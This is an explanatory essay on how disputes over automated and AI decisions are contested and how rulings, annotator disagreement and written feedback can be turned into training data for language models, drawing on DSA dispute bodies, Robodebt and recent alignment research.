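Default decisions are least common for posts that are still online. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can follow the user's link and read the post. It can't do this when the platform has removed the post or suspended the account, so it depends on the platform for the evidence.

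In disputes over suspended accounts, the Appeals Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, or send only the user's profile text. In some cases they argue that suspensions for repeatedly sharing prohibited content fall outside Article 21, but the Appeals Centre disagrees. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

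A default is a reasonable way to settle a dispute, since a user should not lose because the platform has withheld the evidence. It is a poor training label, however, because it records that the platform sent no content and reveals nothing about whether the original decision was right. Suppose a platform trained its moderation model on all 9,092 rulings in users' favour and treated each one as a mistake by the model. If reviewers would have decided the unseen cases in the same proportions as the cases they saw, then the number of defaults with a false label would be about

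0.37 × 1,100 + 0.48 × 1,200 + 0.65 × 5,000 ≈ 4,200

Nearly half of the supposed mistakes would then have been correct decisions, though the true share could be lower if platforms tend to withhold content when they expect to lose. Training on such labels could also make the model more lenient wherever the platform keeps poor records, which would affect suspensions most.

User Rights, an independent body in Berlin, reports a similar problem. According to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases, but in only 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content that it expected the platform to send, it based 66% of its rulings on missing information, and the user won nearly all of these. All five authors have an interest in the system's success,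 because two work for User Rights and the other three work for a company that sells moderation software.

Platforms can also reverse their decisions before the body rules, which happened in 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights. The share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. Some of these reversals must be admissions of error, but a platform may also restore a harmless post because defending its removal would take too much time. An engineer cannot tell which reversals were admissions of error without a stated reason.

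### How often platforms comply

Outcomes differed widely between platforms. User Rights measured how often a platform ended up handling content as User Rights thought it should, including cases where the two agreed from the start. The rate was nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Users who complained got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms.

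The Appeals Centre ruled on more than 1,000 disputes about hateful content submitted by digiQ and two similar organisations, and overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. It knows of only a handful of these rulings that the platforms carried out. In the other cases, they rejected the ruling or did not reply. TikTok was among these platforms, so the high rate at which it carried out rulings from User Rights may not extend to every kind of dispute.

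The DSA puts some pressure on platforms to carry out independent bodies' rulings. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of rulings they implement. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and Article 35 lists carrying out these rulings as one possible measure. This links individual disputes to the wider system only loosely, since a platform could comply by deleting each disputed post and leaving its filters unchanged.

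Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms analyse trends in the rulings, then clarify policies, adjust the thresholds of automated systems and retrain their moderators. They give no example of a platform that has done so. Such an analysis would need rulings with reasons, so the thousands of default decisions would add little to it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a faulty system can keep running while people win cases against it. From 2015 the government compared welfare payments with tax records to find people it thought it had overpaid. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. When someone did not supply more detail, the scheme could divide the annual total evenly between 26 fortnights.

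Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income during those 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each, and the government would demand money back. The fault was in simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but it affected everyone whose income was uneven in this way.

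The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. Other people won on similar grounds. These rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the tribunal did not publish decisions made at its first level. The government could have appealed Carney's decision to the second level, whose decisions were public, but chose not to. It kept raising debts against other people in the same way.

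The Ombudsman, whose job includes investigating systemic faults, examined Robodebt in 2017, but the commission found that officials had misled the office.

Litigation eventually brought the change that the tribunal's rulings had not. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. Officials recalculated it as zero, which settled her complaint and left the court with little reason to rule on the method. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a court order in November 2019 after the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. The government had stopped relying on averaged income alone a few days earlier, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. In 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million.

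The tribunal had correctly identified a fault in the method itself, so that one ruling was reason enough to check every other debt based on averaging. But nobody with the power to stop the scheme had to respond to the ruling. The commission recommended that officials set up a system to identify tribunal cases with significant legal or policy implications, and that important first-level decisions be made public.

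### Conceding the case and keeping the system

Pi and colleagues found similar behaviour elsewhere when they studied 43 publicised challenges to AI systems. They identified six ways in which organisations resisted: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who could bring a challenge and where, defending the algorithm, keeping information secret, and making limited or delayed concessions. Arkansas, for example, made exceptions for individual claimants but resisted a wider audit of its home care algorithm or changes to it. An exception may be the best available result for a claimant who needs care urgently, but it changes nothing for everyone else and can take away the most motivated challenger's reason to continue.

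Denying responsibility is easier when one company builds a system and another uses it. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because employers made the hiring decisions. SCHUFA had made a similar argument about lenders, and courts rejected both arguments.

A court can sometimes order a change to the system itself. This happened in Idaho, where the state used a formula to set care budgets for disabled people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state called the formula a trade secret, and the claimants argued that this denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest cuts to their budgets. Their argument has a constitutional basis. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* explains that the US Constitution's Due Process Clause requires the government to give people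 notice of many kinds of decision and an opportunity to object. In 2017 the claimants won a court order to replace the system. Idaho had still not fully replaced it when Pi and colleagues wrote about the case, fourteen years after it began.

Some institutions respond much faster. The UK government withdrew an algorithm for grading school-leavers' exams in 2020, the same year students protested against it. The harm was obvious and affected many people at once, and the government had another way to award grades. Pi and colleagues argue that having a practical alternative can matter as much as the strength of the challenge. They studied only well-documented public conflicts, so their sample cannot show how often organisations quietly repair a system after a complaint.

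The Lawfare article, which reports on a workshop of officials, engineers, lawyers and people affected by government systems, recommends settling some of these questions before a government buys a system. Contracts should require the supplier to make decisions contestable and prevent it from using trade secrecy to block challenges. Reviewers should be able to consider any facts relevant to the legal standard, even if the system ignores them. For example, if the law promises medically necessary care, a claimant should be able to prove the need with evidence the algorithm never used. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* goes further and calls for remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules".

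### Reports to AI developers

Someone who finds a fault in a general-purpose language model often has no individual decision to appeal, but can report the fault to the developer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing methods from software security, where outsiders routinely report vulnerabilities. It recommends standard report forms, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected, since the same flaw may appear in several companies' models. A completed form would contain much of what a challenge needs, including a specific claim and evidence for it. The developer would still decide whether the report was right and what to do about it.

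Developers also give selected outside evaluators special access to their models. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have both examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These evaluators have no authority to order retraining, which remains the developer's choice.

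## Disagreement among the overseers

In the asthma dispute, a single specialist ruled on the file. If the insurer had sent it to three specialists, it might have received different rulings and had to decide which of them to use to train the model. The right response depends on why the specialists disagree.

Suppose two of the specialists reach opposite conclusions about a similar claim. One may have overlooked a paragraph in the doctor's letter, in which case the insurer can check the surgery's records to see which specialist is wrong. Or both may know that the traveller collected a repeat prescription for an inhaler six months before buying the policy, but disagree about whether this counts as "treatment". If the policy doesn't define the word, the insurer can't resolve the disagreement by checking records and has to rewrite the rule.

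Or the surgery may have lost its records. One specialist gives the traveller the benefit of the doubt, while the other thinks this is unfair to everyone whose premiums pay for doubtful claims. Both understand the facts and the rule, but they have different values. The insurer still has to give the traveller an answer, though it can keep both judgments on record instead of marking one as an error.

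*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement between annotators into three categories: the data, the task and the annotators themselves. These sources can combine, as when people from different groups read an ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways.

### Which disagreements people can talk through

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had 316 paid online workers classify short texts and then discuss the cases on which they disagreed. One task was to spot sarcasm in product reviews. The other, for which participants had a written definition, was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Each group began with three people, split two to one, but in about a third of the groups someone dropped out, leaving one person on each side. After the discussion, participants could keep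 their answer, change it or call the case irresolvable. They also chose the causes of the disagreement from a list.

Groups were much less likely to agree when members thought that the case was subjective, the category was poorly defined or the text contained contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were 88% lower if everyone in a group called the case subjective than if nobody did, and about 77% lower for each of the other two causes. The task made no significant difference once the model accounted for these causes. An organisation would therefore do better to sort individual disputes by cause than to label a whole task objective or subjective.

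Discussion also made people more accurate on the sentences with known answers. Participants who only thought again, or who only saw how others had voted, did not measurably improve, although these comparison groups were small, with about 25 people each. When a group reached agreement, it was more likely to be right if its members had blamed their disagreement on missing context, and less likely if they had thought the case needed more expertise. This is a reason to escalate technical disputes instead of leaving colleagues to talk them through.

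The model used the causes that participants named after the discussion, so some people may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. Research on experts gives some independent support. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), led from the University of Waterloo, covers 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases in which they had to identify stages of sleep. The experts' backgrounds, data quality and the clarity of the guidelines helped to explain both why they disagreed and whether adjudication resolved the disagreement.

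However, more information removes only some disagreements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines how physicians judged AI answers to health questions. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5 but explained only about 3% of the total variation, so supplying the missing facts would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

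*Judgment Sieve* (2023) proposes choosing the remedy based on the source of uncertainty, adding context when an item is ambiguous and having people deliberate when they disagree. It also describes earlier methods for fixing the task itself, such as giving everyone the same reference examples and using measured uncertainty to find unclear guidelines.

### Causes of disagreement in preference data

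In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such causes in two preference datasets for language models. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers, and their preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer, and they diverged on 24%. The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and assigned each one or more of ten causes. The last column of the table below adds the remedy that seems to fit each cause best.

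| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Preserve it, or set a house style |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Preserve it, or set a house style |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Ask the user what they meant |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Adjudicate |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Preserve it |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Ask who the reader is |
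| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Write a rule |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Write a rule, and record dissent |
| Choice between complying and refusing | 5% | 4% | Write a rule, and record dissent |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% | Check what the model can do |

Only the errors clearly need adjudication. A rule could settle many of the other disagreements. For example, if an insurer limits every assessment to 200 words, its annotators can agree about length even if their own preferences differ. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could also impose a limit, but many users would like its answers less.

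People also disagree about the causes. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 contested pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of about 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

### What a single score hides

Developers usually pool annotators' judgments, either by keeping the majority's choice or by training on every label as if one person had given them all. Suppose 60% of the labels prefer answer A to answer B. Under Bradley and Terry's formula, the best-fitting difference in reward is

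r_A - r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The difference is 0.41 whether every annotator leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time, or 60% of the annotators always choose A and the other 40% always choose B. A would be a reasonable choice for the first group, but it is the wrong answer for 40% of the second.

Training can then turn a modest preference into a near-certainty. Suppose the language model initially writes A and B equally often, and the penalty for drifting from its starting point has a weight of 0.1. The model that does best under this objective writes A and B in the ratio

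(0.6/0.4)^(1/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1

so B almost disappears. A majority vote exaggerates the preference before training even starts. If each of three annotators has a 60% chance of choosing A, the majority chooses A about 65% of the time, and the difference in reward rises to 0.61.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models score two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagree about which is better as when they agree. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2's pooled scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points when annotators had strong preferences in both directions. On MultiPref, a language model acting as a judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of those on which they diverged.

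Such judges can also penalise a model for handling an ambiguous request sensibly. The researchers examined the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. Six of these prompts were unclear and had led a model to ask for clarification, and that reply lost in five of the six. An insurer that relied on a similar judge might train its model not to request the surgery's records.

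Developers need to know who gave each label, and to ask some annotators the same question again, to tell whether annotators each lean slightly towards one answer or form two groups with firm views. An annotator who chooses A 60% of the time, independently on each occasion, gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while an annotator with a firm view gives the same answer every time.

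### Judgments with no opinion behind them

Asking again also exposes people who had no opinion in the first place. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched for repeated judgments in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same annotator had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed these to four causes:

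- *No underlying preference* (25 cases): one annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Developers should discard such labels or give them less weight.
- *A preference formed on the spot* (14 cases): somebody scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next. Better questions might help.
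- *A fault in the measurement* (4 cases), such as careless reading. Developers should repair the task or screen annotators.
- *A real but unsettled opinion* (1 case), which is worth keeping.

They also examined PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

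Less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strictness and thus give the strictest annotators more say over what counts as harmful.

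Consistency tests also fail to detect unclear rules. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can apply their own definition consistently and pass the test.

### When several answers are acceptable

Making people choose a single answer can create disagreement between those who would have accepted either one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, therefore let people accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged the three AI answers to each of 107 questions on topics such as religion, language and work. In 85 of the questions (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers, so a procedure that keeps only one would have discarded an answer with majority support. The paper's example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be given as 1957, when Malaya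 became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

The 79% figure doesn't show that participants shared a view about which answers were acceptable. They accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, 72% of answers would have won a majority, and about 80% of questions would have had at least two such answers. Participants were probably not choosing at random, since they gave written reasons, many of them sensible.

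A reward model can give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores. The lower-scoring answer is lost when developers keep only the top answer as a training example, or when training magnifies the small difference in reward.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Professional training does not guarantee agreement, even when safety is at stake. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each wrote 90 of the answers. After practising with the scales for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

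The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. For a single psychiatrist's scores, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists also disagreed more where mistakes would be most dangerous. Their scores deviated from their average by 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD-related behaviour.

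The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the AI's limits. One of them, Rater C, scored 332 of the 360 answers as 2. Of the 170 answers that Rater A scored as 4, Rater C scored 163 as 2. In interviews, Rater C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

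Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could resolve such differences. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and one of them said, "There's no blood test for a good response." A ruling would require one psychiatrist to abandon a defensible approach to treatment.

However, the scores for boundaries seem to result from an unclear rule. If the instructions had stated whether an answer needed an explicit reminder, both psychiatrists could have applied them the same way. They would still have disagreed about what an AI owes its users, but the disagreement would have come up once, when somebody wrote the instructions, instead of in hundreds of scores.

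The agreement figures also include differences in strictness, which matter less for preference pairs. If one psychiatrist scored every answer a point lower than another did, both would still rank the answers in the same order. An inconsistency also weakens the argument that Rater C applied a coherent philosophy. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, yet it interprets Rater C's high scores on the harm scales as a sign that Rater C saw more danger.

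The study used three psychiatrists who each rated every answer once, so it cannot show how common these views are or how often the psychiatrists would have contradicted their own ratings. The researchers present the study as proof that such disagreement exists. They recommend asking experts to state their approach before they begin, keeping their ratings separate, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review.

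### Alternatives to pooling

Pooling gives the most influence to whichever group supplies the most labels, and therefore to the people who recruit the annotators. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, each of which shifts that influence to someone else.

**Predicting a distribution.** A reward model can predict how widely people's judgments vary as well as their average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2023, which Zhang and colleagues tested and modified. It gives each answer a mean score μ and a variance σ², so that

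P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A - μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the scores.

A plain choice between A and B reveals little about this spread. An average difference of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1 and an average difference of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 3 both give A a 60% chance of being chosen. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used ties and the strength of each preference, counting a difference of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. With the smaller spread, about 11% of people would strongly prefer A and 4% would strongly prefer B, compared with 40% and 23% with the larger spread.

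The improvement was modest. Given one MultiPref pair with strongly diverging preferences and one without, the modified model identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time. The earlier version did so 55% of the time and an ordinary reward model 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The modified model also matched the ordinary one at predicting which answer annotators preferred. But training it requires several labels for each pair, and developers must still decide what to do about a divisive pair, such as dropping it, asking users what they want or following the majority anyway.

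Gordon and colleagues proposed *jury learning* in 2022, in which a model is trained to predict how each individual annotator would label an item. Developers then specify a jury, and the system predicts its verdict. For answers about suicide, they might choose four psychiatrists, four crisis counsellors and four former patients. Outsiders can see this choice and object to it, which is difficult when labels are decided by majority vote, because the choice is then hidden in the data.

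The method needs many labels from each annotator, as well as personal information about them. If the data includes only two former patients, the model's predictions about those two will be used to represent everyone like them. The jurors are simulations, so they can't change their minds after hearing an argument. Whoever selects the jury gains the most power, and could try several juries until one gives the desired result.

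**Protecting the worst-off group.** Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. It learns a separate reward model for each group of annotators with similar preferences, and then trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. Suppose one group makes up 60% of annotators and another 40%, and they score three answers as follows:

| Answer | Larger group | Smaller group | Pooled average | Lowest score |
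|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Pooling selects A, which the smaller group dislikes intensely. The MaxMin rule selects C, which gives the larger group 4 fewer points than A and the smaller group 5 more.

The rule assumes that a 6 from one group means the same as a 6 from another. If it doesn't, the harshest scorers can control the outcome. If the rule had been applied to the psychiatrists' raw scores for boundaries, it would mostly have favored the outputs Rater C preferred. The rule also gives power to a small group with extreme views, and to the developers who decide how many groups there are. It gives no protection to an annotator whose views the method assigns to a larger group.

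### Rulings as precedents

Courts handle disagreement differently, by deciding one case, giving reasons, and letting the decision guide later ones. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) applies this idea to AI with an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A town's rule against vehicles in its park clearly excludes cars, but the wording does not settle whether it excludes bicycles, an ambulance or a military truck intended as a memorial. Judges have to use discretion in such cases, and their decisions gradually show where the rule applies. A principle such as "be helpful" has many more unclear cases than a ban on vehicles.

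Precedents might also let people cooperate without agreeing on values. Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that people can often agree on the result in a particular case for incompatible reasons. Two claims specialists might both pay a traveller with a repeat prescription, one out of sympathy and the other because the policy's wording is unclear. Caputo suggests that people who help to write a model's principles should judge concrete examples as well as vote on abstract statements. Nobody had tested the proposal, and the psychiatrists' ratings suggest that people may disagree about concrete cases too. The psychiatrists might have agreed more often on a simple ruling, such as whether an answer was safe to send, than on eight five-point scales.

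Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe how to build a collection of precedents before disputes arise. They began to try the process on requests for legal advice:

1. They collected 33 real or lightly edited questions, many from an online forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data.
2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts identified the facts that affect how an AI should respond, such as whether any of the players were children.
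3. A language model varied those facts to create new cases.
4. Under the proposal, members of the public then correct the cases and rate five types of response to each, from a refusal to a detailed answer. One type asks for more information.

Like Amazon's library of past appeals, the collection works without retraining, and a developer can move it between models. However, the analogy with common law is loose. A court rules on a real dispute after hearing both sides, and explains its decision. The raters judge partly invented cases and give numbers, and a later reviewer may not be able to tell from them which fact was decisive.

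Seeing the reasons for earlier decisions seems to help people learn from them. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) reports an experiment with ten non-specialist eye care professionals. Those who saw both their own mistakes and experts' discussions of difficult cases understood the correct diagnoses better than those who saw only their mistakes.

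A ruling can also lead developers to revise a model's written policy, such as the constitution Anthropic has published for its model Claude. Caputo points out that a model given only a general principle interprets it according to its own understanding of the words. A hard case can show where this understanding differs from what the developers meant. After ruling on the inhaler, the insurer might add a sentence to its policy: "Collecting a repeat prescription is not treatment unless the dose has changed." It would then need to compare the new wording with its earlier rulings on prescriptions and either correct the wording or reopen the cases that no longer fit.

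Schaekermann and colleagues note that experts regularly revise the manuals for interpreting medical images so that the people reading the images agree more often, and suggest that records of deliberation could help with these revisions. When the disagreement is about values, however, rewording the instructions makes the labels consistent by adopting one side's view. The insurer should keep the dissenting opinion so that a later reviewer can reconsider the choice.

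The main objection to precedents is that they entrench early mistakes. Reviewers make their first rulings when they know least about the system, and those rulings influence every later case. Suppose a travel insurer's system decides each claim by a majority of the five most similar past rulings. If three of these mistakenly treat a repeat prescription as treatment, the next traveller with a repeat prescription loses, and once the insurer adds that decision to its collection, there are four mistaken rulings.

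Precedents can bind reviewers without being permanent. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, explains that judges must sometimes follow precedents they disagree with, but that courts can overturn them. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court called adherence to precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command". An insurer could likewise let a senior specialist overturn a ruling. It would also have to record which later decisions relied on that ruling, so that it could reopen them and avoid counting four copies of one opinion as four separate opinions.

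Allowing overseers to overturn precedents lets them correct mistakes but makes rulings somewhat less predictable. The dissenting judges in *Dobbs* accused the majority of abandoning respect for precedent, a principle central to the rule of law. If an insurer overturned its precedents every month, its claims handlers could not tell customers what the policy covers, and its engineers would keep training the model on rulings that were about to change.

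## Turning disputes into training data

Once a reviewer has ruled on a dispute, engineers have to decide which parts of the record to train a model on. Suppose the travel insurer also runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. A claimant asks how long she has to appeal a refusal, and the assistant tells her 30 days. A claims handler who checks the assistant's replies challenges this one because the policy allows 60. Her team leader upholds the challenge and adds that the assistant probably confused the appeal limit with the 30 days customers have to send missing documents. A claimant who read the reply on day 40 might have given up an appeal she could still make.

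### One ruling in five forms

Engineers can turn this ruling into at least five kinds of training material.

| Form | What the engineers store | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected example | The question and the answer "60 days" | The right answer | The mistake and the reason |
| Preference pair | The question and both answers, with "60 days" marked as better | The right answer and the mistake | The reason |
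| Critique and revision | The question, the wrong answer, the explanation and the corrected answer | Nearly everything in the ruling | How far the correction should reach, unless the critique states it |
| Grading rubric | Checks for new answers: gives 60 days, counts from the date of the refusal, does not confuse appeals with missing documents | The standard behind the ruling | The original answer, and anything nobody wrote down as a check |
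| Reward-model update | New weights that score "60 days" above "30 days" | An effect on the scores of later answers | The text of the dispute |

With a corrected example, engineers train the model to produce the new answer word by word, without using the old one. A preference pair includes the old answer, so training can also push the model away from it. Neither format includes the team leader's explanation, which would help with a question about missing documents, for which 30 days is the correct answer.

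A rubric lets a grading model apply the explanation to answers nobody has disputed. An answer that gives 60 days but counts from the date of the trip would pass one of the rubric's checks and fail another. Engineers usually update a reward model from one of the other forms, so the update lacks any information that form left out. They also can't tell what the reward model learned by reading its new weights.

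Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange training methods in a similar order, from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce it to a preference. They warn that a model trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. An insurer could reduce this risk by including failed challenges in the training data, with the assistant's original answer as the correct response.

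### Whether explanations help a model correct itself

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping a name or number for a wrong one. The same model, rather than a person, wrote feedback on the errors. They then asked models to improve the answers with and without this feedback. A small model fixed 43% of the errors without feedback and 78% with it, while a stronger model fixed 86% and 96%. Another model decided whether each error was gone, and it agreed well with human checks on these planted errors. Automated judges that compared the two revisions directly often missed the genuine fix.

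Detailed explanations helped a model solve many problems that it could not solve by trying again. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on mathematics with right-or-wrong scores and collected the 29% or so of training questions that it still failed on all four attempts. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model fixed 7% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer made no difference. With a step-by-step critique, it fixed 55%. A deadline is easier to correct than a proof, because the assistant only has to replace a number. The explanation matters more for related questions, where repeating the new number would be a mistake.

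These figures are for revisions the model made while it could see the feedback. The claimant's next question will arrive without a critique, so training has to make the improvement permanent. In *self-distillation*, as *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes it, the model answers a question, receives feedback and answers again, and engineers then train it to give the second answer when it sees only the original question. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that existing versions do not guarantee steady improvement, partly because they can miss how an early choice of words affects later parts of the answer. It proposes a version with such a guarantee.

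Zhang and colleagues combine revisions with ordinary scores. They use revisions only when all of the model's first attempts are wrong, then train on the first attempts and a few revisions together, with extra weight on words in the revisions that the model was unlikely to produce. On eight sets of reasoning problems, one model's average score was about 4.5% higher than when trained with scores alone. The critiques came from models or fixed rules, so the experiment did not test how well people's explanations work.

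### Conditioning a model on feedback

Self-distillation treats feedback as information about a failed attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with methods that treat feedback as a goal, in which the model learns what kind of answer earns what kind of comment. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, call a model trained this way a *feedback-conditional policy*. "Policy" here means the language model that writes the answers. The method has four steps:

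1. The model answers many questions, and a reviewer comments on the answers.
2. Engineers put each comment in front of its question and train the model to reproduce the answer that earned it. After the comment "Wrong, the policy allows 60 days", the model learns to write "30 days".
3. Engineers put favourable comments in front of questions, and the model writes new answers to match them.
4. The reviewer comments on the new answers, and training continues with those comments in front.

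In use, the question always comes with a favourable comment. It seems odd to train a model to reproduce mistakes, but the model learns them as answers that earn criticism. In the ideal case,

P(answer given question and comment) ∝ P(answer given question) × P(comment given question and answer)

where the first factor on the right describes the original model and the second describes the reviewer. Suppose the assistant originally answers "30 days" 70% of the time and "60 days" 30% of the time. A careful reviewer calls the 60-day answer correct 95% of the time and the 30-day answer correct 5% of the time. With the comment "correct" in front, the assistant gives the right answer with probability

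(0.30 × 0.95)/(0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

If a careless reviewer approves half of the 30-day answers, the result falls to about 0.45. The method depends on the reviewer's accuracy, which is an argument for adjudicating comments before training on them.

The researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 27.0% before training, 28.8% after the first two steps and 38.7% at the end of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning from scores reached 38.4%, so keeping the full text of the feedback gave no clear advantage in accuracy in these tests. It did give engineers more control. On one set of problems, accuracy was 68.5% with a favourable comment in front of the question and 17.1% with a very negative one.

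Luo and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, as the reviewer. When it wrote like a casual user instead of a professional, the trained model's average accuracy was 2.5 points lower but still well above the untrained model's. Comments about length caused more trouble, because praise for concise answers made the model write shorter ones, which earned more praise. The answers kept shrinking until the researchers removed comments about length.

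The experiments also relied on scores and known answers more than the paper's title suggests. In the first stage, the researchers used one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. They also used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to decide which comments were favourable. Rulings from a contestability channel could supply this information, because each ruling records whether the assistant was right.

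### Teaching a reward model from a few critiques

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. With only two choices, a model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, and ordinary training still rewards it. For example, it might prefer the 60-day answer because it sounds more polite. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to check the model's reasons. The training data contained 60,000 preference pairs, only 12,000 of which had a human critique.

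1. A large language model turns each human critique into a list of key points. A second model learns to produce such lists from the question and the two answers, so it can also write them for pairs that nobody critiqued.
2. A third model, the verifier, compares the reward model's critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect.
3. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique scores 2m/(2m + u + 2e).
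4. During training, the reward model earns nothing for choosing the wrong answer. For choosing the right one, it earns 1 plus a bonus based on the critique's score.
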